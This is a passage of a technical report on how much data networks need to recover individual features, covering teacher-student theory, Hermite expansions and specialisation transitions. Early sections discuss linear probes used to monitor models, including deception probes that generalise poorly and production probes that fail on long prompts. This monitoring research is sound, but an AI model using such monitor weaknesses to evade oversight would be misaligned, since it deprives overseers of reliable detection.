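# How much data a network needs before it represents a feature: Bayes-optimal learning transitions and the evidence from interpretability

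## What it means for a network to have learned a feature

A neural network turns an input into an answer through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings, describes these activations in terms of features. A feature is a pattern that stands for something in the input, such as the colour red or a false statement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature more precisely as a geometric structure among the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects what the model does with it. The simplest such structure is a direction. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations for an input $x$ and $\phi$ is the direction for a concept, the projection $\phi\cdot h(x)$ measures how strongly that concept is present. The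 linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts are represented as directions. It works well for some concepts but has clear counterexamples for others, so the survey treats it as a useful approximation.

For certain simplified networks, theorists can calculate how many training examples even the best possible learner needs to recover a given feature. The answer is often a threshold. Below it, the learner fits blends of many features, which already let it make fairly good predictions.

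Suppose a language model correctly distinguishes honest answers from deceptive ones on every test its developers have. It may represent deception as one direction, or it may use a weighted mix of deception, evasive phrasing and mentions of money that happens to give the right answers on those tests. The two kinds of model would give different answers only on new material, such as a plainly worded lie that doesn't mention money.

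The difference matters to anyone who monitors a model through its activations. Researchers often do this with a linear probe, a small classifier fitted to the activations to detect one concept. Google DeepMind uses probes in its public Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing probe designs did poorly on long prompts after training on short ones. If a model does not yet represent a concept as a direction, a probe may find nothing, or it may find the blend and look reliable until the inputs change.

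Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. They tested it on three other sets of deceptive and honest answers, measuring the chance that it ranked a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing. The role-play probe scored between 0.61 and 0.87, while probes trained on the new sets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe had learned a poor direction for detecting it. Restricting that probe to between 8 and 15 well-chosen directions of variation closed most of the gap, although choosing them required labelled examples from the new sets. Yoo and Skapars suggest that ordinary probes combine general signs of deception with surface cues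 from their training set. This explanation concerns the probe, and the experiment covers one model and includes no causal test, so it leaves open how the model itself represents deception.

Other results also show that a probe can rely on different parts of a network than the model's answer does. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares the components that feed a probe's score with those that drive the model's answer. Removing components that mattered only to the probe made its score collapse but rarely changed the answer, while removing those that mattered only to the answer changed it every time and barely affected the probe. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of recurrent networks that solve puzzles, probes for the same target pointed in noticeably different directions from one random seed to the next, with an agreement of about 0.71. On mazes, high accuracy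 did not guarantee a reproducible direction. Barez and colleagues also point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures that carry refusal.

### Blends, composites and superposition

"Mixture" can mean two quite different things, and only one of them concerns a shortage of data.

In the sense that matters for learning thresholds, a mixture is a combination of several target features, the hidden directions that really determine the labels, which a network can fit without recovering any one of them. A small example shows how that is possible. Let the correct label be $a^2+b^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the input's projections onto two hidden directions. A network that computes $s=(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $t=(a-b)/\sqrt2$ instead gets

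$$s^2+t^2=a^2+b^2,$$

the right label on every input, though neither $s$ nor $t$ is one of the original features. With two directions each blend still resembles its ingredients. With several hundred, a typical blend has almost nothing in common with any single one.

The other sense concerns composite concepts. A vision model may represent a red square by adding its direction for "red" to its direction for "square", with no direction reserved for red squares. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) analyses idealised geometries of this kind, in which each component concept has its own direction at right angles to the rest. A search for a dedicated red-square direction would fail even though the model has fully separated the component concepts, and more data need not change that.

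Conversely, a network can learn a composite without learning its parts. In a network with two hidden layers, the labels depend partly on the product of the two weight matrices. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli et al., 2025) finds that a learner can recover this product partly independently of its factors, much as one can know that two numbers multiply to 12 without knowing which two. This case counts as a blend because the individual features stay unresolved.

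In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Single neurons then respond to several unrelated concepts. This looks like blending, but each feature may still have its own well-defined direction, so a neuron that responds to several concepts is weak evidence that the network has seen too little data.

### Teacher and student

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list a formal definition of features among the field's open problems and call for learning theorists and interpretability researchers to work more closely together. They think theory could establish when assumptions such as linear representation hold, while interpretability would supply concrete phenomena for the theory to explain.

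The teacher-student set-up offers one precise definition, at the price of an artificial world. One network, the teacher, generates the labels. Another, the student, learns from them. In the version of Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, the teacher has one hidden layer of $k$ neurons and labels an input $\mathbf x$, a list of $d$ random Gaussian numbers, by

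$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\sigma(\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf x)+\sqrt{\Delta}\,z .$$

Each neuron projects the input onto its own direction $\mathbf w_i$ and applies a nonlinear activation function $\sigma$. The teacher sums the outputs with weights $v_i$ and adds random noise of variance $\Delta$ to produce the label. Each $\mathbf w_i$ is a target feature, and the size of $v_i$ is that feature's readout strength, which determines how much it affects the label.

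The student must infer the directions from $n$ labelled examples. The ideal method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weights before any data. Each example then multiplies the probability of candidate weights $\mathbf W$ by $\exp\!\big(-(y-f_{\mathbf W}(\mathbf x))^2/2\Delta\big)$, where $f_{\mathbf W}(\mathbf x)$ is the label those weights would give without noise. Candidates whose predictions are far from the label lose nearly all their probability. Rescaling the probabilities to total 1 after all $n$ examples gives the posterior.

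The Bayes-optimal learner predicts the output for a new input $\mathbf x$ by averaging $f_{\mathbf W}(\mathbf x)$ over the posterior. It is given the activation function, the prior and the noise level, and lacks only the teacher's weights. (Nguyen and Barbier also give it the readouts, which makes no difference in large networks because there are only $k$ of them, compared with $kd$ inner weights.) No other method has a lower expected squared error, so no training procedure can recover a feature from $n$ examples if the Bayes-optimal learner cannot.

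The overlap $q_i$ is an exact measure of recovery here. It is the dot product of the teacher's $i$-th direction with the $i$-th direction in a set of weights drawn from the posterior, both scaled to length 1. It equals 1 when the two directions coincide. Two unrelated directions in $d$ dimensions have a dot product of order $1/\sqrt d$, about 0.07 for $d=200$, so an overlap near 0 is expected by chance in a large network. Specialisation means that individual student neurons have aligned with individual target features.

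A target feature is a direction in input space, whereas the probes used in interpretability identify directions in activation space. The two correspond in the one-layer network, where the activation of a student neuron aligned with $\mathbf w_i$ depends on the input only through the projection $\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf x$, but they need not correspond in a deep network.

Much of the theory concerns the interpolation regime, where the number of examples $n$ is comparable to the number of trainable weights. If the network's width grows in proportion to $d$, then $n$ is of order $d^2$ in this regime. Barbier and colleagues argue that large language models operate in a similar regime, since compute is used most efficiently when parameters and training tokens are scaled up together. The resemblance is loose, because proportional growth does not determine the ratio of tokens to parameters, and a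 transformer is far more intricate than the teacher above.

### Hermite polynomials, and why the activation function matters

Which blends a student can learn depends on the shape of $\sigma$. To see how, theorists split the function into Hermite polynomials, a family that begins

$$\mathrm{He}_0=1,\quad \mathrm{He}_1=x,\quad \mathrm{He}_2=x^2-1,\quad \mathrm{He}_3=x^3-3x.$$

The product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero over Gaussian inputs, so each polynomial contributes a separate part of the label. The expansion of $\sigma$ in these polynomials is $\sigma(x)=\sum_\ell \frac{\mu_\ell}{\ell!}\mathrm{He}_\ell(x)$, where $\mu_\ell$ is the average of $\sigma(z)\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(z)$ over a standard Gaussian $z$.

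Take a neuron that cubes its input. Since

$$x^3=(x^3-3x)+3x=\mathrm{He}_3(x)+3\,\mathrm{He}_1(x),$$

its coefficients are $\mu_1=3$ and $\mu_3=6$, and the others vanish. The cube contains a linear part. In a teacher built from such neurons, the linear parts add up to $3\,(\sum_i v_i\mathbf w_i)\cdot\mathbf x$, which involves a single direction, the weighted sum of all the target features. A student can learn that sum perfectly and know nothing about any of its members.

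The quadratic term carries more information, in the matrix $\sum_i v_i\mathbf w_i\mathbf w_i^{\top}$, but it can still leave the features unresolved because rotated directions can give the same labels, as in the example of $a^2+b^2$. Cubic terms can distinguish the rotated directions from the original ones. With $s$ and $t$ as before, $s^3+t^3=(a^3+3ab^2)/\sqrt2$, which is not $a^3+b^3$, so a student that has blended the two features makes errors. For teachers with Gaussian weights, individual features become recoverable only through terms of order three and higher.

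Odd functions such as tanh have no quadratic term. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has both a linear and a quadratic term. When these low-order terms are present, a student with modest data can use them without specialising. This creates a low-data regime, called the universal phase, in which the student learns only mixtures.

### Gradual and sudden recovery

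The same coefficients decide whether a feature arrives gradually or all at once. Nguyen and Barbier reduce the question to a teacher with a single feature. Let $\lambda=n/(d\Delta)$, the number of examples per dimension divided by the noise. The overlap is then the value of $q$ between 0 and 1 that maximises

$$F(q)=\lambda\sum_\ell\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\,q^\ell+q+\ln(1-q).$$

The sum grows with agreement with the teacher, and its weight increases with the amount of data. The remaining terms are a penalty on high overlap that does not depend on the data. Near $q=0$ the penalty behaves like $-q^2/2$, so the outcome depends on whether the sum grows faster or slower than $q^2$. For activation functions that consist of one Hermite polynomial, scaled to unit variance, the maximum is as follows (in the quadratic case, the overlap ignores the sign of the direction, which cannot be determined from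 the labels).

| Activation function | Overlap as $\lambda$ grows | Kind of transition |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{He}_1$ | $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, positive from the first data on | none |
| $\mathrm{He}_2$ | 0 up to $\lambda=1/2$, then $1-1/(2\lambda)$ | continuous |
| $\mathrm{He}_3$ | 0 up to $\lambda\approx1.46$, then a jump to about 0.65 | discontinuous |

For familiar activation functions, the lowest-order term determines the type of transition. For a single feature, Nguyen and Barbier find no transition with ReLU and a continuous one with the absolute value. With many features, the linear term no longer helps distinguish them, because it reveals only their sum. If the quadratic term is also missing, as with tanh, each feature appears in a jump. These results rest on heuristic methods from statistical physics and on numerical checks. Full proofs exist only for simpler models.

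### Enough data, and enough training

The thresholds in the table are information-theoretic, which means that below them no method can recover the feature, however long it runs. A practical training method may need more data, and that larger amount is called the algorithmic threshold. The function $F$ gives an idea of why the two thresholds differ. In the cubic case, $q=0$ remains a local peak for every value of $\lambda$, so a method that starts with no knowledge and improves by small steps can stay there even when $\lambda$ is well above the value at which a higher peak appears elsewhere. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which common training methods either missed the specialised solution for some teachers or needed time exponential in $d$ to reach it.

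A network can therefore lack a feature because it had too few examples or too little optimisation. A teacher-student experiment can vary the two separately. Nguyen and Barbier trained each student network for 10,000 passes over a fixed data set and changed the size of the data set between runs, so each point on the resulting curve is a different network at the end of training.

Language models usually go through most of their training text only once, so the number of examples seen is the batch size times the number of steps, and it grows in proportion to training time. If a feature appears halfway through training, the network may have just received enough data to identify it, or it may have had enough data long before and needed more steps to reach the solution. Simon and colleagues describe a well-known rule of thumb that training stays nearly the same if one doubles both the batch size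 and the learning rate (the size of each update) and halves the number of steps. This rule does not help distinguish the two explanations, because the change leaves both the number of examples and the sum of the step sizes the same. Separating the effect of data from that of training time requires training several models to completion, each on a different amount of text.

Barbier and colleagues make theoretical claims only about what trained networks can do with a given data set, not about how learning unfolds during training. A series of checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save during one training run, is therefore at best an indirect test of the theory.

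### Four claims to test

Carried over to networks in general, the theory yields four claims:

1. A blended stage comes first. With little data the network already predicts usefully, while its overlap with every individual target feature stays near zero.
2. Features arrive in order of strength. Barbier and colleagues describe the readout strength as a signal-to-noise ratio for each feature separately, so the features with the largest readouts need the least data.
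3. Arrival is abrupt. A true jump exists only in the limit of infinitely large networks. In a finite one the overlap should climb steeply within a narrow range of data sizes.
4. The theory gives the right amount of data: the climb happens near the calculated threshold.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. In ordinary linear regression, large coefficients stand out from the noise before small ones do, which fits the claim about order, but there is no blended stage and no threshold. The optimiser alone can cause an abrupt drop in error halfway through training. The claim about location is the hardest to test, because the test requires values for the noise, the readout strengths and the activation function, which are seldom available outside artificial settings.

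Even the overlap cannot be measured for a language model, because there is no teacher to compare it with. Researchers instead choose a concept to look for and use a proxy for the learned feature, such as a probe direction, a circuit (a set of weights or components that together carry out an identifiable computation), or an entry in a sparse dictionary (a set of directions fitted to a model's activations so that each activation can be rebuilt from a few of them). Feature strength also needs a proxy, usually how often a concept or fact occurs in the training text. Nguyen and Barbier cite the steep fall-off in word frequencies as a motivation for studying features of unequal strength, but add that such frequencies do not directly measure how important a feature is.

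## A one-hidden-layer network whose features all count equally

In the teacher-student set-up, the experimenter can measure the overlap directly because they have the teacher's weights. The simplest version of the problem has one wide hidden layer and the same readout strength for every neuron, so no feature is easier to learn than another. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, January 2025) solved this version approximately for nearly any activation function. Barbier and colleagues gave the calculation a better theoretical basis in May and extended it to deeper networks in October. Earlier theories of this kind mostly covered networks with a few neurons, or wide networks whose neurons square their input.

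The width $k$ grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$, and the number of examples $n$ in proportion to $d^2$. The ratio $\alpha=n/d^2$ measures the amount of data. Most of the simulations use $d=150$ and $k=75$, which makes 11,250 inner weights, so $\alpha=1$ means 22,500 examples, or two per weight. With all readouts equal to 1, the teacher's labels are

$$y=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf x)+\sqrt{\Delta}\,z .$$

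The factor $1/\sqrt k$ keeps the labels the same size in wider networks, and each target feature $\mathbf w_i$ has a length close to 1.

### What the student learns first

The Hermite expansion of the activation function splits the teacher's noiseless output into a linear term, a quadratic term and the rest. Leaving out a constant, which the student can read off from the average label, the output is

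$$\mu_1\,\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf x+\frac{\mu_2}{2}\left(\mathbf x^{\top}\mathbf M\,\mathbf x-\operatorname{tr}\mathbf M\right)+\text{higher-order terms}.$$

Here $\mathbf s=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_i\mathbf w_i$ is the sum of the features, up to scale, and $\mathbf M=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\mathbf W^{\top}\mathbf W$ is a $d\times d$ matrix, where the rows of the weight matrix $\mathbf W$ are the features. (If the readouts $\mathbf v$ differ, $\mathbf M$ becomes $\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\mathbf W^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf v)\mathbf W$.) Each higher-order term depends on the features through an array with as many indices as the term's order.

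The size of these objects largely determines the order in which the student can learn them. The table gives their sizes for $d=150$ and each term's share of a single neuron's output variance, calculated from the Hermite coefficients.

| Term | Independent entries | Share for ReLU | Share for tanh(2x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 150 | 73% | 84% |
| Quadratic | 11,325 | 23% | 0 |
| Higher-order | 573,800 for order three alone | 3% | 16% |

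The student learns the linear term first, because $\mathbf s$ has only $d$ entries and a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to estimate it. For ReLU with noise variance 0.1, the formula in the January paper gives an alignment between the student's $\mathbf s$ and the teacher's of about 0.43 at $n=d$ and 0.92 at $n=10d$. At $\alpha=1$ and $d=150$, the alignment is above 0.99. The student has therefore learned the sum of the 75 features almost perfectly by the time $n$ is of order $d^2$.

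The matrix $\mathbf M$ has about $d^2/2$ independent entries, which equals the number of examples up to a constant factor. The student therefore learns $\mathbf M$ gradually as $\alpha$ rises, and this gradual learning accounts for most of the improvement in the universal phase.

The higher-order arrays are much too large to estimate entry by entry. ReLU happens to have no cubic term, and the array for its fourth-order term has about 22 million entries. These arrays do all derive from the same 11,250 weights, so a student that knew the weights would get every one of them at once. Without that knowledge the higher-order terms look random. Each is a sum of small contributions from many neurons, which makes the total close to Gaussian, and Barbier and colleagues show that the universal phase is equivalent to a simpler problem in which the teacher has only its linear and quadratic terms and the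 label noise is larger. The noise variance rises from $\Delta$ to $\Delta+g(1)$, where

$$g(q)=\sum_{\ell\ge3}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\,q^\ell$$

measures how much of the higher-order variance a student accounts for when its overlap with the features is $q$. For ReLU $g(1)$ is about 0.011, and for tanh(2x) about 0.103.

A student that had learned $\mathbf s$ and $\mathbf M$ exactly would account for about 97% of the variance of a ReLU neuron's output, even though its overlap with every feature was near zero. Barbier and colleagues describe the student in this phase as learning the best quadratic approximation to the teacher. It still adapts to the data, and it does better than kernel ridge regression, a standard method that fits only the output weights on a fixed set of features.

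The name "universal" refers to the distribution of the teacher's inner weights. When $d$ is large, the error from estimating $\mathbf M$ is the same whether the entries of $\mathbf W$ are Gaussian or take only two values, provided the mean and variance are the same. In simulations with two-valued weights, the error below the threshold matched the curve calculated for Gaussian weights.

### Knowing the matrix without knowing its rows

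The earlier example of $a^2+b^2$, worked out with numbers, shows how a student can know $\mathbf W^{\top}\mathbf W$ and not $\mathbf W$. Take two neurons and two input dimensions, and ignore the scaling. Let the features be $\mathbf w_1=(5,0)$ and $\mathbf w_2=(5,5)$. Then

$$\mathbf W^{\top}\mathbf W=\begin{pmatrix}25&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}25&25\\25&25\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}50&25\\25&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

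Now blend the two features by a rotation:

$$\mathbf u_1=0.6\,\mathbf w_1+0.8\,\mathbf w_2=(7,4),\qquad \mathbf u_2=-0.8\,\mathbf w_1+0.6\,\mathbf w_2=(-1,3).$$

The blends give the same matrix,

$$\begin{pmatrix}49&28\\28&16\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\-3&9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}50&25\\25&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

On the input $(1,1)$, the original features have projections 5 and 10, and the blends have projections 11 and 2. The squares add up to 125 in both cases, as they would for any rotation. But the cubes add up to 1,125 for the features and 1,339 for the blends.

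The linear term adds one more constraint, because the projections sum to 15 in one case and 13 in the other. That would be enough to identify the features, apart from their order, if there were only two neurons, but it hardly helps with 75. A rotation of 75 features has $75\cdot74/2=2{,}775$ independent angles, and fixing the sum of the features removes only 74, leaving 2,701.

A typical rotation of so many features puts a little of each into every blend. According to Barbier and colleagues, each student neuron in the universal phase has an overlap of order $1/\sqrt k$ with all of the teacher's neurons. For $k=75$ this is about 0.12, little more than the overlap between two random directions in 150 dimensions. Even exact knowledge of $\mathbf M$ would give the 75-dimensional space that the features span, but no information about which directions within that space are the features.

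### Where the threshold lies

Barbier and colleagues trace the term "specialisation" to physicists' work in the 1990s on committee machines, which are one-hidden-layer networks with a small, fixed number of neurons. In that work, the specialisation transition was the point at which hidden neurons started to learn different features.

For a wide network the definition uses the overlap function $\mathcal Q(v)$, the typical overlap between the student's and the teacher's weight vectors for neurons with readout $v$. Equal readouts reduce it to a single number $q$. The specialisation threshold is

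$$\alpha_{\rm sp}=\sup\{\alpha : q=0\},$$

the largest amount of data at which a Bayes-optimal learner still has no overlap with the features.

The theory finds $q$ by scoring each possible overlap and taking the one with the highest score. The score is the free entropy, a term from statistical physics for the average logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant, here per example. It increases with both how well student networks with a given overlap fit the labels and how many such networks there are. Almost all settings of the weights have an overlap near zero with the teacher, so aligned networks are rare. More data makes the fit count for more while the number of candidate networks stays the same, so with enough data the aligned networks score highest even though there are few of them.

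The balance is easiest to see for an odd activation function and Gaussian weights. There is no quadratic term, and the January formula then reduces to maximising

$$F(q)=\frac{n}{kd}\,\ln\frac{\Delta+g(1)}{\Delta+g(1)-g(q)}+q+\ln(1-q).$$

The fraction compares the unexplained variance at zero overlap with that at overlap $q$, and its logarithm is multiplied by the number of examples per weight. The remaining terms penalize alignment and are the same as for a teacher with a single feature. As with a single cubic neuron, the penalty for a slight alignment always exceeds the gain, so the maximum jumps from zero overlap to a high value.

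Take the cubic activation $\mathrm{He}_3/\sqrt6$, for which $g(q)=q^3$. Maximising $F$ gives the following thresholds.

| Noise variance $\Delta$ | Examples per weight at the threshold | Overlap just above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.86 |
| 1.25 | 3.05 | 0.71 |

With little noise the threshold comes close to one example per weight, the point at which there are as many equations as unknowns.

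For activation functions with a quadratic term, the free entropy must also account for $\mathbf M$. Knowing the rows of $\mathbf W$ gives a student partial knowledge of $\mathbf M$, so the formula counts only the additional information that the labels give about it. The threshold then has no such simple expression, but Barbier and colleagues computed it numerically. For ReLU with Gaussian weights, $k=d/2$ and noise variance 0.1, they found $\alpha\approx5.54$. At $d=150$ this is about 125,000 examples, or 11 per weight. With a noise variance of 0.0001, the threshold falls to about 0.5, which is one example per weight.

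This large difference makes sense because ReLU's higher-order terms carry so little variance. Their variance of 0.011 is about a ninth of the noise in the first case and more than a hundred times the noise in the second. The threshold depends on how clearly the labels show the part of the teacher that distinguishes features from blends, which may be a tiny fraction of what the student has to predict. The numbers of parameters and examples are therefore not enough to predict when features appear.

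With equal readouts, the whole network has a single transition. Barbier and colleagues predict that the student's neurons specialise together, except for at most a vanishing fraction. The labels do not depend more on one feature than another. Alignment also reinforces itself, because as $q$ rises, the unexplained variance $\Delta+g(1)-g(q)$ shrinks and the terms that acted as noise stop obscuring the remaining features. If the readouts differ, there are several transitions instead of one.

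### Quadratic and odd activation functions

The main exception is a purely quadratic activation with Gaussian weights, for which a student never specialises, however much data it has. The labels depend on $\mathbf W$ only through $\mathbf M$, which stays the same when the features are rotated. A Gaussian prior also gives the rotated features the same probability as the originals, so neither the data nor the prior can be used to tell them apart. Maillard and colleagues found in 2024 that, without label noise, such a student can still reach perfect prediction at a finite value of $\alpha$, because it learns $\mathbf M$ exactly without recovering any individual feature.

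Reordering the neurons also leaves the labels unchanged, but it does not have this effect, because 75 neurons have only about $e^{252}$ orderings, and an exponent of 252 is small compared with 11,250 weights. The rotations form a continuous family with a number of angles of order $d^2$, comparable to the number of weights. Barbier and colleagues conclude that a small hint about the teacher's weights could not remove the rotational ambiguity, whereas the order of the neurons does not affect the result.

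The prior can remove it, though. If every weight is either $+1$ or $-1$, mixing two weights in the proportions 0.6 and 0.8 gives values such as 1.4 or $-0.2$, which the prior rules out. Only reorderings and changes of sign remain possible, and the theory predicts specialisation even for a quadratic activation.

There is also an argument that the universal phase has to end for two-valued weights. Each such weight contains at most one bit of information, a limit that Gaussian weights don't have. In the Gaussian theory, the information per weight keeps growing with $\alpha$, so beyond some amount of data the theory cannot describe a two-valued teacher.

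Odd functions are exceptional in a different way because they have no quadratic term. Once the student has learned the linear term, it can learn nothing more until it specialises, so the error stays flat up to $\alpha_{\rm sp}$ and then drops suddenly. For tanh(2x), the error on this plateau exceeds the label noise by 0.103, the whole variance of the higher-order terms. With ReLU, the error is already falling before the threshold as the student learns $\mathbf M$.

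The blended stage also depends on the activation function. A teacher with the purely cubic activation $\mathrm{He}_3/\sqrt6$ has no linear or quadratic term, and below the threshold its student does no better than always predicting zero. Common activation functions have large low-order terms, so a student can typically make useful predictions without recovering the features, but this is not a general property of learning with little data.

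### Simulations that start at the teacher

To test the theory, the researchers drew student networks from the posterior and measured their errors and overlaps. For Gaussian weights they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves the weights in many small steps and, in the long run, visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. For two-valued weights they used the Metropolis-Hastings method, which proposes random changes and accepts or rejects them. The error of a single posterior draw exceeds the label noise by twice as much as the error of the Bayes-optimal average does, so they halved the measured excess before comparing it with the theory.

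Such samplers can take impractically long to reach the part of weight space that holds most of the probability. The researchers therefore used informed initialisation, in which the sampler starts at or near the teacher's own weights. This is legitimate because, in the Bayes-optimal setting, the teacher's weights are statistically indistinguishable from a draw from the posterior. The useful quantity is how much of the overlap remains after the sampler has moved away from its starting point.

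In May Barbier and colleagues reported a run below the threshold, for ReLU with equal readouts, $d=200$, noise variance 0.1 and $\alpha=1$. The student began as an exact copy of the teacher, but the sampler then lost the features. Agreement fell to zero on all the higher-order terms they tracked, stayed near 1 on the linear term, and settled at the predicted value on the quadratic term. In a similar run from January, with a cubic polynomial activation and readouts of $\pm1$, the overlap fell to zero at $\alpha=0.5$, but at $\alpha=5$ it held steady at a positive value close to the predicted one.

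These are the most direct simulations of the blended stage. The sampler starts at the right answer, so it drifts away because the data are too weak to keep it there, not because it searched poorly.

The error curves also agree well with the theory. At $d=150$ and $k=75$, informed runs with ReLU and with tanh(2x) followed the predicted curve for specialised students. So did runs with two-valued weights and three polynomial activation functions, at a much higher noise variance of 1.25. GAMP-RIE, an algorithm that estimates only $\mathbf s$ and $\mathbf M$ and so cannot specialise, provides a separate check on the universal phase. Its error followed the universal curve, even at amounts of data where specialised students do better.

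Informed runs are much weaker evidence for the location of the threshold. If the overlap survives, most of the posterior may lie near the teacher, or the sampler may be stuck in a small region that it would eventually leave. The second happened with two-valued weights, where informed runs already followed the specialised curve with less data than the calculated transition requires. Barbier and colleagues located the transition by comparing the free entropies of the two kinds of solution, so its position depends more on the theory than on the simulations.

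We also cannot tell from an informed run whether a learner without access to the teacher would ever find the features. For ReLU with equal readouts, samplers that started from random weights stayed on the universal curve.

### Approximate and unproved steps

The calculation relies on the replica method, a heuristic from the physics of disordered materials that averages a logarithm by studying several copies of the student at once. One further assumption is that the outputs of the teacher and of several students on the same input jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. Barbier and colleagues tested this at $d=300$ with ReLU and found a close fit, with an average relative error of 1.5% in one measure of the joint distribution. Another assumption is that each student neuron aligns with at most one teacher neuron, which rules out partial solutions where a neuron learns a blend of two or three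 features.

The hardest step is handling the matrix $\mathbf M$, whose entries depend on each other because they come from the same weights. The January version treated the two phases separately and assumed that the off-diagonal entries of $\mathbf M$ were independent in the specialised phase. The May version covers both phases with one formula and keeps more of the dependence, but it still replaces the true distribution of $\mathbf M$ with a simpler one that matches it on average. Barbier and colleagues say they do not expect the formulas to be exact. By October they had conjectured that the theory is exact in some cases and given a partial proof for a special kind of activation function.

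The known discrepancies between theory and simulation are small, but they occur near the calculated transition. In the January simulations with ReLU, the measured errors deviated slightly from the theory around $\alpha=4$, not far below the transition at 5.54, possibly because the networks were too small.

The purely quadratic case is more worrying. Applied without correction to Gaussian weights, the May formula predicts a positive overlap with the features, although rotational symmetry rules that out. Its free entropy is within 1% of the correct value, but the free entropy varies so little with the overlap that an error of this size, which may be only numerical, changes the answer from no features recovered to some. The theory can therefore match the free entropy closely and still be wrong about the features. In wider networks, with $k$ at least about as large as $d$, the formula gives the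 right answer.

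## The same network when some features drive the labels more than others

With equal readouts, all features become recoverable with the same amount of data. In May 2025 Barbier and colleagues also studied a teacher whose readouts take four values in equal proportions, $\pm3/\sqrt5$ and $\pm1/\sqrt5$. The squared readouts still average 1, so the labels keep the same overall size, but half of the features have readouts three times as strong as the other half's. They used the activation function tanh(2x), with $d=150$, $k=75$ and noise variance 0.1.

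In both the theory and the simulations, the strong features align first. The student neurons with readouts $\pm3/\sqrt5$ gain a positive overlap at one transition, while the overlap for the weak features stays near zero until a second. Maximising the free entropy for this network gives transitions at about $\alpha=1.0$ and $\alpha=5.5$, or roughly 22,000 and 124,000 examples. Between them, the student has recovered half of the features individually, but only the weighted sum of the other half.

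Weak features need about 5.5 times as much data as strong ones, which is less than the ninefold difference in how much variance each contributes to the labels. The gap in data is smaller because the student has already learned the strong features by the second transition, so their higher-order terms no longer act as noise.

Barbier and colleagues also tested Gaussian readouts, this time with ReLU. They sorted the neurons by readout into 50 bins between $-2$ and 2 and measured the overlap in each bin at four amounts of data. The results agreed with the theory, which predicts that each readout value has its own threshold and that recovery spreads from the largest readouts towards zero as the amount of data grows. In the limit of an infinitely wide network, the transitions never end, because some features with readouts closer to zero always remain to be learned.

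### Treating the other features as noise

Nguyen and Barbier expressed this as an explicit formula in May 2026. They absorb the factor $1/\sqrt k$ into the readouts, so the squared readouts sum to 1 instead of averaging 1. A readout of $3/\sqrt5\approx1.34$ in a network of 75 neurons becomes $1.34/\sqrt{75}\approx0.155$. In these units, $(n/d)\,v_i^2$ equals the number of examples per inner weight, $n/(kd)$, times the square of the original readout.

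Their derivation assumes an activation function with no quadratic term, such as tanh. It also assumes that $n$ is much larger than $d$, so the student already knows the linear term and only terms of order three and higher remain. The method, known as leave-one-out or the cavity method, singles out one feature and asks what the rest of the network looks like from its point of view:

$$y=v_i\,\sigma(\mathbf w_i\cdot\mathbf x)+\sum_{j\ne i}v_j\,\sigma(\mathbf w_j\cdot\mathbf x)+\sqrt\Delta\,z .$$

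The student's best estimate of the middle sum is its posterior average. Subtracting this estimate from the label removes the other features' contribution except for the estimation error. This error is a sum of many small, weakly related terms, so Nguyen and Barbier treat it as Gaussian noise.

Its variance follows from the overlaps. A feature with overlap $q_j$ leaves $v_j^2\,(g(1)-g(q_j))$ of its variance unexplained, where $g$ is the sum over Hermite terms from the previous section. Adding this up over the features gives the remaining error $\varepsilon$, which is also the squared error of the Bayes-optimal learner's predictions, not counting label noise. (Strictly, the sum should leave out feature $i$ itself, but one feature is usually a small part of the total.)

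What is left is a single feature observed through noise of variance $\Delta+\varepsilon$. Dividing by $v_i$ turns it into the one-feature problem from the start of the report, with noise variance $(\Delta+\varepsilon)/v_i^2$. The solution to that problem is a function $m(\lambda)$, the value of $q$ that maximises $\lambda g(q)+q+\ln(1-q)$. The overlaps therefore satisfy

$$q_i=m(\mathrm{snr}_i),\qquad \mathrm{snr}_i=\frac{(n/d)\,v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\sum_{j}v_j^2\,\big(g(1)-g(q_j)\big).$$

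These are fixed-point equations, because the overlaps depend on the error and the error depends on the overlaps. They are easy to solve numerically because we only need to find one number, $\varepsilon$. Any guess for $\varepsilon$ determines every overlap, and the overlaps then give a new value of $\varepsilon$. The solution is the guess that equals this new value.

The function $m$ is zero up to a critical value and then jumps. Feature $i$ is recoverable when

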